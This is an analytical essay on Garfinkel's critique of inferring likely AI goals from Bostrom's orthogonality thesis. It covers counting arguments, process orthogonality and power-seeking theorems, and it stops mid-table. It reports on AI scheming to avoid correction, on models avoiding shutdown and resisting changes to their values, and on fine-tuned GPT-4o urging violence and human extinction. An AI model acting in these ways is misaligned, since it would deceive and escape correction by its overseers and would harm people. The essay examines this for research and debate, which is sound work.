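# Garfinkel's objection to the orthogonality thesis: what possible goals say about likely ones

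## Bostrom's thesis and the argument it supports

The orthogonality thesis holds that a mind with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any ultimate aim. A machine could be far better than any human at planning and still pursue something people would find pointless or monstrous. Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its standard wording in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and repeated it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which became the main statement of the case that advanced AI could destroy civilisation.

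Ben Garfinkel, who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, as Bostrom did, accepts the thesis but objects to a use of it. Writers on AI risk often went from saying that a superintelligent machine could have terrible goals to expecting that it probably would. Garfinkel thinks the thesis does very little to support that step.

### What the thesis claims

Bostrom's thesis is that an agent of almost any intelligence could "in principle" have "more or less any final goal". He asks the reader to picture a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other, where nearly every point represents an agent that could exist. Most of the later confusion comes from overlooking part of Bostrom's careful wording.

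Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which does not include wisdom or decency. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Even if it is, the man could still be a superb planner, which is all that Bostrom's definition requires. The same reasoning answers an objection from moral philosophy. Suppose that moral facts exist and that anyone who fully understands them must act on them. A machine could still plan brilliantly while lacking whatever faculty it takes to understand them.

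A "final goal" is something an agent pursues for its own sake. Someone who saves money to buy a house wants the money only as a means. Means depend on intelligence, since a cleverer agent picks better ones, but the thesis concerns only final goals. In Bostrom's examples, a machine's only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or to calculate digits of pi for ever.

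"More or less" allows for some real exceptions. A very simple system may not have the memory to hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent agent with an urgent wish to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Stuart Armstrong, another researcher at the institute, defends the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence* but calls it false if taken literally. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, and goals so complex that they cripple the agent, such as one that would take five planets' worth of material to write down. These exclusions still leave an enormous range of possible goals.

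The words "in principle" matter most for the dispute with Garfinkel. In a footnote, Bostrom explains that the thesis makes most combinations of goal and intelligence logically possible. It does not follow that anyone would find it practically easy to give a superintelligent machine some chosen goal, whether an arbitrary one or one that respects human beings. So the thesis has this form:

*For nearly every intelligence level i and final goal g, there could exist an agent with intelligence i and final goal g.*

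A forecaster needs a different quantity:

*P(g | d, i): the probability that a system has final goal g, given that its developers used process d and that it reached intelligence i.*

The orthogonality thesis is about which goals are possible, and it puts almost no limit on which are likely. Suppose one way of building AI produces a machine with the intended goal 99 times in 100, and another does so once in 100. The thesis is true in both cases. It would hold even if more intelligent systems strongly tended to have better goals, as long as exceptions were possible.

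### Why many people accept it

Armstrong argues for the possibility claim using AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that pursues whatever reward signal it receives. AIXI needs infinite computing power, so nobody can build it. But Armstrong imagines a similar agent with some strange goal G, which has to design a smaller AI that could run in our world and would achieve G. If the ideal agent would succeed, then a design for an intelligent real-world agent with goal G exists, whether or not anybody ever finds it. A sceptic could dispute that it would succeed. Armstrong answers that the sceptic must then believe that, for some goal G, no efficient real-world algorithm could have G, no training could instil it, and a human society with vast resources and a million years would fail to design a machine that had it. The sceptic must also believe that a rich society that badly wanted to achieve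 G could not do so itself, which Armstrong finds the hardest to reconcile with what we know of people. This list is more persuasive than the thought experiment. People have pursued a very wide variety of ends with great competence, and it is difficult to see what would stop a machine from doing the same.

Armstrong says his arguments make the thesis more likely to hold for machines that people could actually build, but do not prove it. He also observes that a particular team using particular methods will build the first advanced AIs, and will probably aim for a narrow range of goals. He comes close to Garfinkel's position when he concludes that, for designers, the relevance of the thesis is "mainly limited to a warning" that intelligence alone will not guarantee good goals.

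Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays were the main source of arguments about AI catastrophe before Bostrom's book, holds a stronger version of the thesis. He separates a weak form from a strong one in *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. The weak form is the familiar claim that for any achievable goal, some possible agent pursues it. The strong form adds that such an agent need not be twisted or inefficient, because having the goal adds no difficulty beyond that of achieving it. To illustrate this, Yudkowsky imagines aliens who offer you a fortune for every paperclip you make. You would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many, and a machine that simply wanted paperclips could do the same reasoning without the payment.

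The strong form could be false. A machine that truly loved paperclips might need a blind spot to keep it from noticing how pointless they are, and the blind spot might make it less capable than a machine that made paperclips for pay. Yudkowsky thinks no such handicap is necessary. Even if he is right, the strong form describes the thinking that a finished agent has to do, not how hard it is for developers to produce that agent or how likely they are to produce it by accident. Arbital explicitly limits the thesis to the claim that "there exists at least one possible agent" of the right kind, which doesn't cover what a human researcher would want to build. The thesis also implies that a kind superintelligence is possible, so it is as much a premise for optimists as for pessimists.

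### From the thesis to the disaster

The orthogonality thesis alone does not imply that a superintelligence would be dangerous, since one whose goal was to count grains of sand might do only that. The argument for danger also needs a second claim, which Bostrom calls instrumental convergence, that a wide range of final goals give an agent reason to seek the same means. He lists five things that usually help an agent achieve its goal: continuing to exist, keeping its goal unchanged, becoming smarter, having better technology, and controlling more resources. Even an agent with a modest goal may seek these means. One that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources to check repeatedly that it had made 32, if checking had no downside and it had no better use for its time.

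Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for catastrophe needs a strong version of the instrumental convergence claim and that none of the leading defences establishes one. This argument concerns whether agents with a wide range of goals would seek power to a dangerous degree. Garfinkel's objection is about which goals they would have to begin with.

The classic case also involves a sudden jump in capability. Garfinkel (2018), in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, describes a story that recurs in the early writing. Over a short period, a single system becomes much more capable than any other system or any human. Its makers then give it a goal, usually a simple one, and it pursues that goal in a way they never intended. In the best-known illustration, the owner of a paperclip factory receives a superintelligent machine with a slot for a goal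 and enters "maximize paperclip production". The machine works out that the best plan is to take over the world's resources and turn them into paperclips, and by then nobody can stop it.

Laid out as an argument, the story runs roughly like this:

1. One system quickly becomes so capable that nobody can correct it or switch it off.
2. Its final goal differs from what its makers wanted, perhaps only because they left something out.
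3. Its intelligence does not lead it to repair the goal.
4. A goal of this kind gives it reason to gather resources and remove threats.
5. So it takes what people need in order to live, or removes the people.

The orthogonality thesis supports the third line by countering the idea that any mind clever enough to take over the world must also be wise enough not to want to. Instrumental convergence supports the fourth. Neither supports the second line, that the goal will be wrong. The thesis shows only that the goal could be wrong, while the argument requires a substantial probability that it will be.

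Bostrom also writes that a superintelligence which cares only about the digits of pi is "probably technically easier" to build than one that values human welfare. This 2012 claim is about engineering, and whether it is true depends on how people actually build these systems, not on whether the orthogonality thesis is true.

### How developers give AI systems their behaviour

Most advanced AI systems today are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Developers set these numbers through a training procedure rather than by hand. The system produces an output, a rule called the objective function scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly so that the system's output would score better next time. This process repeats an enormous number of times.

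In reinforcement learning the system takes actions and receives rewards, and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. The objective function is then called the reward function. For a chess program it might be as simple as one point for a win and none for a loss. The program starts by playing at random and improves because training favours moves that tend to lead to wins.

Developers usually train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of writing. It gains much knowledge and skill this way, but at this stage it will continue a threatening letter just as it would a recipe. Post-training then shifts its behaviour towards what its developers want. They may train it to imitate good answers, or have people or other models rate its answers and use reinforcement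 learning to favour the highly rated ones.

An objective function is part of the training procedure, not an instruction stored in the finished system. If the system has goals of its own, they are whatever training produced, and they may or may not match the objective function.

### Where Garfinkel made the objection

Garfinkel developed the objection in public over about two years, and later accounts sometimes run the versions together.

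- In 2018 he gave a talk at EA Global in London, a conference of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out where money and effort do the most good. He remarked there that the standard story has the order of events backwards. In machine learning, developers tend to specify a goal or a source of feedback first, and the system becomes capable under its direction. The phrase "process orthogonality" does not appear in the talk.
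- The phrase comes from his slides "Unpacking Classic Arguments for AI Risk", which were in circulation by July 2020. He used it for the assumption that giving a system capabilities and giving it goals are independent processes.
- In July 2020 the careers organisation 80,000 Hours released episode 81 of its podcast, a long interview of Garfinkel by Howie Lempel. They had recorded it about a year earlier, so it reflects his views of around 2019.
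- Also in July 2020, Garfinkel opened a question thread on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site. He wrote there that he no longer found the central argument of *Superintelligence* very compelling, though he still regarded AI safety and governance as high priorities for research. When a reader protested that others had seen the problems earlier, he agreed, and named Robin Hanson and Katja Grace as authors of good critiques from more than a decade before.

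Garfinkel rejects the popular objection that a truly smart machine would know better than to want paperclips. In a follow-up to another reader on the forum, he wrote that he doesn't consider the orthogonality thesis or instrumental convergence incorrect as people usually state them. He thought people drew the wrong conclusions from them, and he acknowledged that he might not have stressed this enough in the interview and the slides.

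## Whether possible goals tell us about likely ones

People who drew those wrong conclusions usually relied, openly or not, on a counting argument, which infers what the actual design will be like from what most possible designs are like. Garfinkel spells it out in the podcast interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). The argument is that there are a great many ways to design a superintelligent system, and most of them give the system a goal that would lead it to harm people, since so many goals give an agent reason to seize resources. It concludes that the system somebody eventually builds will probably be harmful.

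Garfinkel thinks counting possible designs is a bad way to predict technology. Each window on an aeroplane could be open or shut, so 100 windows allow about 10^30 combinations, and only one has them all shut. Most possible aeroplanes therefore have at least one window open. Nobody expects to board one with an open window, because the people who build aeroplanes want the windows shut and make sure that they are.

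He makes the same point with preferences over the objects in a room. Suppose, to use an invented number, that the objects can be arranged in a million ways, and that an agent's preferences rank these arrangements from best to worst. The present arrangement comes first in only one in a million of the possible rankings, so an agent with a random ranking would almost certainly want to move something. But people who visit a room mostly leave the furniture where it is, because their preferences aren't random.

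Neither example shows that AI developers will select as well as aircraft engineers do. An engineer can see whether a window is shut, but nobody can yet reliably determine a neural network's final goal by inspecting it.

### How strong the selection has to be

The count still tells us something, as another invented example shows. Suppose a superintelligent system could have any of 1,000 goals, of which 990 are dangerous and 10 are benign. If the development process picked one with equal chances, the system would be dangerous 99% of the time. Now suppose the process favours benign goals, so that each is *w* times as likely to emerge as each dangerous one. Then:

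*P(dangerous) = 990 / (990 + 10w)*

When *w* is 99, the odds are even. The danger falls to 1% when *w* is 9,801. If there were 999,990 dangerous goals and still 10 benign ones, the process would need to favour each benign goal by 99,999 to 1 to reach even odds.

So the count determines how strong the selection must be, while its actual strength depends on the developers, their data and their training methods. People who shut aeroplane windows overcome odds far worse than a factor of 9,801 without noticing.

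### What Bostrom used the thesis for

Bostrom introduced the thesis to correct a different mistake. His paper opens by warning against assuming that machines will have human motives. He borrows an example from Yudkowsky, who noted that old science-fiction magazines showed bug-eyed aliens carrying off women in torn dresses, as if a giant insect would find them attractive. Many people made a similar assumption when they expected intelligence to give AI good values, and a claim about what is possible is enough to answer them.

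Bostrom also denies that the thesis makes a superintelligence unpredictable, and he gives three grounds for prediction:

- **Design.** If the designers can reliably give the system a goal, we can predict that it will pursue the goal they chose.
- **Inheritance.** A machine that copies a particular human brain in detail might keep that person's motives, although the copying or later enhancement could corrupt them.
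- **Convergent instrumental reasons.** Instrumental convergence may let us predict some of a system's means even if we don't know its final goal.

None of Bostrom's ways of predicting a system's motivation involves a random draw from the space of possible goals. The argument from design works only if developers can give a system the goal they want, which is the point in dispute. But Bostrom clearly saw that a forecast needs facts about how a system came to exist, and the counting argument leaves those facts out.

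### Who has to prove what

Some defenders of the classic arguments accept that nobody will draw a goal at random but think that counting possible goals still shifts the burden of proof. Suppose someone is about to roll a many-sided die that you know is loaded, but you don't know how. You first believe that only one symbol brings disaster, then learn that every symbol but one does. You should become much more worried, even though the symbols are not equally likely. Similarly, someone who assumed that AI would be safe by default should reconsider on learning how many goals are dangerous.

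Another version concerns a distant planet. You can be very confident that the farthest Earth-sized planet in the Milky Way does not have Earth's continents, because maps like Earth's are a tiny fraction of the possible ones and you know of nothing that would favour them. This holds even though planets don't form by random draw either, and the Earth-sized planet whose map we know best does have those continents. On this view, the optimist has to explain why AI would land in the small safe region.

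These analogies hold for someone who knows almost nothing about how AI will be built. They become weaker as that person learns more, since evidence about how someone loaded a die can outweigh any count of its sides. Developers, unlike whatever shapes a planet's coastline, are trying to produce a particular result. One could equally reason from past technology, most of which does roughly what its makers want. Defenders answer that one could also reason from invasive species, which often displace the natives, or from the unintended side effects of new inventions. Choosing among these comparisons requires some knowledge of how AI development works, and once someone has that knowledge, counting possible goals adds little.

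Critics also question whether most possible goals are dangerous. Bostrom's instrumental convergence claim covers only a "wide range" of goals, but the argument depends on the vast majority being dangerous. Whether they are depends partly on bounded goals, which an agent can satisfy without limitless effort, such as putting a strawberry on a plate and then doing nothing else. Defenders say that such goals turn out to be dangerous when one tries to specify them in detail. The critics reply that people have such goals all the time without trying to take over the world. Nobody knows how to write either the strawberry goal or a limitless goal into a machine as a formula, so the difficulty of doing so is no reason to treat limitless goals as standard.

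The defenders' best answer is that people are a misleading example, because they already care about other people. Suppose you woke up in a robot body on an alien planet, much cleverer than the aliens who had trained you, and they told you to put a berry on a plate. You might well ignore the berry and look for a way to get home. The story is a fair warning about a machine with other goals. But it assumes that you arrive with many ambitions from elsewhere, and the two sides disagree about whether training gives a machine anything comparable.

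### An incomplete argument or a mistaken one

A reader on the EA Forum offered Garfinkel a more conciliatory view. The reader argued that the classic theses are correct and that any case for catastrophe needs them, but that people had applied them too directly to the real world. Anyone making that case, the reader said, must also show that the orthogonality thesis applies to how people actually develop AI, and that the resulting goals resemble those that lead to instrumental convergence. The reader compared the early arguments to the vague first picture in a new science, which later researchers fill in, and thought the only error was to treat that picture as the whole case.

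Garfinkel replied that the two theses are "not nearly sufficient to establish a high level of risk", though many presentations had treated them as almost enough. He was more critical of the classic prediction of a sudden jump in capability, which he thought might be false. He also had some sympathy for a looser worry that if AI systems become more powerful than people, it may be hard to rule out small but extremely important differences between their goals and ours.

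The difference between an incomplete argument and a mistaken one matters less than whether readers noticed the gap. The name of the thesis may have made it harder to notice. Many people understand "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated", and critics have accused advocates of sliding between three claims:

1. An intelligent system could have almost any goal.
2. There is a substantial chance that it will have a dangerous one.
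3. Intelligence and goals are statistically unrelated, so a dangerous goal is almost certain.

Bostrom and Armstrong argue for the first. The second could be true, but it needs its own evidence. The third is much stronger, but even it leads to near-certain disaster only if we also assume that goals are a random draw. The charge does not fit Yudkowsky's summary of the case, written for the economist Bryan Caplan, which followed the familiar theses with further reasons why the problem might be hard to solve.

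### What happens when one counts neural networks

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, attack a newer version of the argument, which concerns scheming. A scheming AI behaves well during training because it has a hidden goal and wants to avoid correction. Joe Carlsmith, in a long report on the subject, observed that an honest system needs fairly specific goals to score well, while a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, since it would score well as a tactic. In that sense there are "more" schemers, so other things equal we might expect training to produce one.

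Belrose and Pope answer with a parody. By the same reasoning, a neural network should memorise its training examples and fail on everything else, because there are far more ways to be wrong about new examples than right. Their example is a network that learns to add two four-digit numbers by training on 992 problems. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to answer every problem while getting those 992 right has about 430 million digits. Almost all of these ways fail on new problems, yet real networks learn to add numbers that were not in their training examples.

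Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed that failure is also possible by deliberately training networks to score almost perfectly on their training examples and no better than chance on others. These bad networks lie close to the good ones that ordinary training finds. So training can select against an enormous majority of possible outcomes, which means that *w* in the invented example can be gigantic. But this training selects for correct answers to new questions of a familiar kind, and a scheming system would also give correct answers, at least until it had a chance to do something else.

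A commenter under Belrose and Pope's essay builds on this difference and also argues that the parody counts the wrong things. Many settings of a network's internal numbers can produce the same behaviour, and simple behaviour corresponds to more settings than complicated behaviour. If one counts settings, or gives simpler programs more weight, a counting argument no longer predicts that networks will fail on new examples. It may still predict bad goals, because a program that fills in its goal with whatever random data are in memory could be simpler than one that specifies helpfulness. If the system understands that it is in training, it can score well whatever its goal, so training scores don't weed out the bad ones.

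This reply seriously weakens the parody. It also changes the original argument, which now depends on claims about which programs training favours and whether the system can already plan and deceive. The commenter accepts that counting provides negligible evidence if there are other reasons to rule out scheming. No one has shown that networks store goals in a form that random data could fill. Belrose and Pope doubt that most networks have a separate place for a goal. They think a "goal" is usually a convenient description of learned behaviour. If so, it is a mistake to count goals as if they existed before the behaviour.

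They conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. Their criticism of counting arguments does not justify such a low number, because refuting a bad reason to expect scheming does not show how likely it is. Success at addition is also weak evidence about what a system that can plan and deceive would do when it has new opportunities.

### There is no neutral way to count

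The dispute rests on the principle of indifference, the rule that one should give equal probability to every outcome when there is no reason to favour any. But the resulting probabilities depend on how one divides up the outcomes. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a post from May 2026, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. Suppose an equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners on the circle, and someone draws a random chord, a straight line joining two points of the circle. The puzzle is how likely the chord is to be longer than a side of the triangle.

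- Pick the two endpoints at random, and the answer is 1/3.
- Pick a random point along a random radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, and the answer is 1/2.
- Pick a random point inside the circle and make it the chord's midpoint, and the answer is 1/4.

Each method treats different things as equally likely, and no fact about circles makes one method correct. The phrase "a random goal" is ambiguous in the same way. One could list goals by their wording, by the states of the world they favour, or by the network settings that produce them, and each list would give a different proportion of dangerous goals.

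In the discussion below the post, a defender objects that friendly goals would be a tiny share of possible goals under almost any reasonable way of counting. The author answers with an example from biology. Only a vanishingly small fraction of the possible DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution has produced legs over and over. We don't know how hard it is to set up a process that favours "don't kill us" as reliably as evolution has favoured legs.

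The author concedes that counting arguments provide some evidence, but less the further they are from how developers actually train systems. The defender treats the count as a starting point and says that almost all of the revision to it comes from the details of training. The two therefore disagree about little except the starting number, which in the defender's illustration is astronomically small and has an invented exponent.

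### Theorems about seeking power

Some researchers have tried to strengthen the argument by proving that most goals favour power. Thorstad examines the best-known result, which Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. It concerns an agent that moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. The theorem defines what "most" goals favour by swapping a set of rewards around among the states and counting how many of the resulting versions favour each action. Roughly, if one action leaves the agent with all the options that another would and more, at least as many versions favour the first action as the second. An agent that has been switched off can only stay off, so in this sense most goals favour avoiding shutdown.

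We can't work out from the mathematics which version an agent will have. Thorstad considers someone who gives a value of 1 to helping an old lady across the street and −100 to robbing her. Swapping the numbers produces a person who would rather rob her, but it doesn't follow that the first person could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options would raise the share of swapped versions that favour a crime, but it wouldn't make the first person any more likely to commit one.

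He also shows how much the result depends on the way one describes the choices. If one replaces the single "off" state with a large enough network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, such as counting different sheep, the same theorem implies that under most goals the agent does best by going there. This would be an easy way to make machines safe. One could object that a sensible agent would see little difference between being off and counting sheep for ever, but then the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do, and the original conclusion about shutdown relied on that number.

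Even a firm proof that machines avoid shutdown would not show that they would disempower humanity. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank for it, because he cares about other things too. An agent would cause a catastrophe only if it wanted power enough to override everything else it values.

Thorstad is less convincing about what AI systems would value. He asked OpenAI's chatbot GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that a system need not interpret an instruction in a stupidly literal way, but a written answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about what a far more capable system would do when it could act.

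### Whether real models' preferences vary freely

If goals and intelligence varied independently in the systems people build, more capable models should not have values any more alike than weaker ones do. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested something close to this. They gave 23 language models pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers presented each pair in both orders and repeated the questions, then fitted a score to every outcome using this formula:

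*P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))*

Here μ is the average value a model appears to place on an outcome, σ² is how much that value varies, and Φ converts the result into a probability. The model should choose the outcome with the higher average more consistently when the gap between the two averages is larger relative to the variation.

The scores became more similar as models became more capable, including across models from different families. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that pretraining on overlapping data caused this. The similarity is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, since a very different model could still exist, but it is evidence against treating each new model's goals as an independent draw from all possible goals.

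The models were not converging on values their developers would obviously endorse. More capable models were more averse to coercive power but less willing to have their own values changed. GPT-4o's choices implied it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

These measurements call for caution. A model that must answer with one letter will produce a preference even if it has no settled one. Less capable models also answered less consistently, which makes their scores noisier. Noise makes models with the same underlying preferences look less alike, so some of the apparent convergence could come from better measurement. When the researchers asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, even the largest models named their highest-scoring option only a little over 60% of the time. The scores are an imperfect guide to what a model will write,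 and the study did not test whether they predict what a model does when it can act over a long period.

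## Whether goals and capabilities are built separately

Counting possible goals would make more sense if developers first built an intelligent system and then picked its goal from a long list. Garfinkel thinks writers on AI risk often pictured the work this way, for instance when they spoke of "loading" a utility function (a rule that assigns a value to every outcome) into a system that was already intelligent. This picture depends on the process orthogonality thesis, the idea that giving a system capabilities and giving it goals are independent processes.

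Bostrom's thesis does not imply that goals and capabilities are built separately. Adults come in almost every combination of height and weight, but a growing child gains both at once. In the same way, nearly every combination of intelligence and goal could be possible even if every practical method of making a system more intelligent also changed its goals.

In the classic story, an AI system becomes capable before it is given a goal. In his 2018 talk, Garfinkel called this "the reverse of the way machine learning research tends to look today", where the goal or feedback comes first. For example, a half-trained chess program is already a weak chess player, and it was never a skilled strategist without a goal.

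### Goals as descriptions of behaviour

Garfinkel wrote on the EA Forum in 2020 that a system has the goal of doing X if it is sometimes useful to think of it as trying to do X. For example, we can usefully think of a person as trying to avoid pain or support a family, and of a chess program as trying to win. He sees development as a long series of changes to how a system behaves. If the process orthogonality thesis were true, we could separate the changes that affect capabilities fairly cleanly from those that affect goals. He thinks a great many changes affect both, and his slides listed four examples.

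The simplest example of one change producing both a goal and a capability is a thermostat. Until someone connects the thermometer to the heater's switch, neither part has a goal. Once they are connected, it makes sense to describe the device as trying to keep the room at 20 degrees, and it can also do so. The example is awkward in one respect, because turning the dial afterwards changes the goal without changing the capability.

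Programmers changed Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, by editing its program. If they had raised the points it gave a position for a well-protected king, it would have chosen moves that protected its king more often. If the new number was a good one, it would also have won more games.

In reinforcement learning, a learning algorithm repeatedly updates the agent. Garfinkel's example was OpenAI Five, which learned to play the team video game Dota 2. At first, such an agent has no skill, and describing it as trying to win isn't very useful. After enough updates, it plays well and we can predict its moves by assuming that it wants to win, but no particular batch of updates added that goal.

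In human evolution, the changes were genetic mutations. A mutation that made infants more interested in faces, for instance, would change what they seek out and probably also make them better at reading other people. Garfinkel doubts that anyone could sort our genes into "capability genes" and "goal genes".

Garfinkel's argument depends partly on his defining both goals and capabilities as summaries of behaviour, since a change in behaviour would then often alter both. Someone who thinks of a goal as a distinct part of a mind, which a researcher might one day locate, could accept all four examples and still expect to find that part in an advanced system.

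### The objections on the forum

A reader of the 2020 thread thought the examples suggested that goals and capabilities can be built separately. The reader suggested that most of the progress behind Deep Blue came from general advances in computing, and that its makers applied a method for evaluating chess positions afterwards. The AI company DeepMind had also used general reinforcement learning methods on many different Atari games. The reader added that people's values can vary a great deal with no apparent change in their ability to get what they want, and gave psychopaths as an example.

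Garfinkel conceded part of this. He wouldn't be surprised if adding a minus sign somewhere in Deep Blue's code produced a program that seemed to be trying to lose. He thought it would probably be worse at losing than Deep Blue was at winning, but it might still be quite good. He also agreed that better hardware and basic research help people build all sorts of systems, but said that a new agent's goals and capabilities still take shape together during training. This seems the right answer to the Atari example. The same algorithm can train one agent to play Pong well and another to play Breakout well, but swapping the reward doesn't make the Pong agent good at Breakout.

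The reader then tried a narrower claim, that an agent's final goal need not change as its capabilities improve. Its instrumental goals, the things it wants only as means, do change, because an agent that plans better will choose better ones. Deep Blue's only final goal was to win at chess, and a reinforcement learning agent's only final goal is to maximise its score.

Garfinkel answered that the line between final and instrumental goals is fuzzy too. He doesn't think there are definite answers to questions such as which of his cat's goals are final, or what its utility function is. More simply, the reader's claim that the agent's final goal is to maximise its score also assumes that training succeeded in passing the objective on, and much of what people worry about is whether it does.

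Later in the exchange, the reader admitted to having assumed, without noticing, that process orthogonality somehow follows from the orthogonality thesis. Garfinkel had criticized the classic arguments for relying on the same assumption.

### Ngo's version

The AI researcher Richard Ngo found it unclear what "orthogonal" means when applied to processes, and in 2021 he offered a more exact statement. A process for developing an intelligent, goal-directed system satisfies his version of the thesis if:

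1. it contains two subprocesses, possibly running at the same time, one of which builds in intelligence and the other goals; and
2. the first could vary greatly in how intelligent it makes the system, and the second in which goals it specifies, without either much affecting how well the other works.

Ngo's main improvement is to ask this question separately for each method of building AI, so the thesis can be true of one method, false of another and roughly true of a third.

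The orthogonality thesis is true of Monte Carlo tree search, a technique used in game-playing programs. The program tries out many sequences of moves from the current position, spends more effort on the promising ones, and picks the move that has led to the best results. Its intelligence is in the search, which is separate from the scores that define its goal. If a programmer reverses the sign of every score, the same search becomes very good at finding ways to lose. The thesis is also true of AIXI, the ideal agent in Armstrong's argument, which simulates all possible futures and can do so in pursuit of any reward. So in some systems, including the idealised agents that theorists found easiest to reason about, the intelligence can be built first and given a goal afterwards.

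Deep Blue is further from the ideal. Its designers guided its search with many rules of thumb specific to winning at chess, and they would have had to rewrite these to make it pursue another objective intelligently. This is why Garfinkel expected the program with the minus sign to be somewhat worse at losing than it had been at winning.

The thesis looks least plausible for a system that developers train from scratch on a single objective. Even if the system learns exactly the intended goal, developers are limited to objectives that can produce intelligence. An agent trained only on a very simple task will never acquire complex skills. The training data also limit the goals, because developers can't instil a goal that depends on things missing from the data. A machine whose only goal is to count the sand on Boracay, Bostrom's example, could exist, but training a system only to count sand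 would probably make it good at counting sand but poor at strategy.

Large language models are the difficult case. Ngo thought it conceivable that pretraining mostly determines a model's capabilities and post-training mostly determines its goals, in which case the thesis would be mostly true of these models. He called it an open question how much pretraining shapes the final goals and how much post-training improves capabilities. Garfinkel's point about the order of events fits the game-playing agents of 2018 better than today's chatbots, because pretraining gives a chatbot wide knowledge before anyone trains it to be helpful. But developers now also use reinforcement learning in post-training to make models better at mathematics and programming, so that stage adds skill too.

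Ngo's last case is an agent that plans ahead in detail and chooses among its plans with a reward model, a separate network that scores their outcomes. If developers could train the reward model on its own and plug it into a planner that already worked, the thesis would hold. But the reward model has to interpret the planner's internal representation of each outcome. Training the two together would make this much easier, but then they would no longer be separate.

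None of this made Ngo optimistic. If the most effective ways to build intelligence also tend to produce particular goals, the risk depends on how dangerous those goals are.

### Why the newer arguments need some separation too

A commenter under Ngo's post agreed that a strong version of the thesis is wrong, because an agent has to learn a goal that makes it behave well in training. But the commenter thought capabilities could still advance faster than alignment, and cited 2-D robustness.

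In *2-D Robustness*, Mikulik (2019) explains the idea, which he developed with Joar Skalse, Chris van Merwijk and Evan Hubinger. A trained system that meets a situation unlike any in its training might break down, or it might remain competent while pursuing something other than the objective its developers trained it on. Both would count as failures in an overall performance score, but the second is more dangerous because a competent system might obstruct people who try to switch it off. Mikulik therefore treats robustness as having two dimensions, capabilities and alignment, and he notes that for some systems we would prefer total confusion to competent pursuit of the wrong objective.

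The commenter argued that much of the case for expecting inner misalignment would fail if capabilities could not get ahead of alignment in this way. So some version of process orthogonality matters even to people who no longer think that a goal is inserted into a finished machine.

This is a good reply, but it requires only that goals and capabilities can diverge after developing together, which is a weaker claim than the thesis Garfinkel attacked. Our ancestors acquired a taste for sugar along with the skills to find it, and the taste served them well. People in a city full of sweet shops have the same taste and far better means of satisfying it, which damages their teeth. Ngo answered the commenter by calling process orthogonality "somewhat true" as a simplification. He said that some interventions affect only capabilities or only alignment, but that the simplification fails on closer inspection,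 for instance when one considers the whole curriculum an agent would need to become generally intelligent.

Mikulik admits there is no obvious way to measure the two dimensions, and the discussion below *2-D Robustness* shows why. One commenter proposes to infer what reward a system seems to be pursuing in the new situation, train a second system on that reward, and count how many steps the second one needs to match the first. But one can't infer an agent's goal from its behaviour without assuming something about its skill. Someone who assumed that a chess beginner was playing perfectly would have to conclude that the beginner wanted to lose. A defender of the distinction replies that we usually have other information. People can tell incompetence from bad intentions in one another, and researchers can give a model more training or a different prompt and see whether the failure goes away.

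### Experiments that change a model's conduct

Ngo's open question about language models is partly experimental. If post-training can change what a model tries to do without changing its abilities, that is some evidence that goals and capabilities are separable.

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training the finished model a little further on only examples of insecure computer code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a quick way to make money, and advocated wiping out humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

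In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader test that measured abilities separately. They fine-tuned eight openly available models on each of 13 datasets known to cause the effect, such as insecure code and bad financial advice. They then tested the models on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery, and left out items on the same subject as the training. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control model on the same questions with good answers. The controls barely changed, so the bad answers caused the effect.

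They measured each shift as a share of the room the original model had left to get worse:

*Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)*

The rate of a bad behaviour is r before fine-tuning and r′ after it. If a model deceived in 50% of its answers before fine-tuning and 70% after, Δ would be 0.4. For each model, the table shows the average shift, the change in average score on three ability tests (science questions, arithmetic problems and following instructions), and the change in how often its answers were coherent.

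| Model | Misalignment shift (Δ) | Ability, percentage points | Coherence, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
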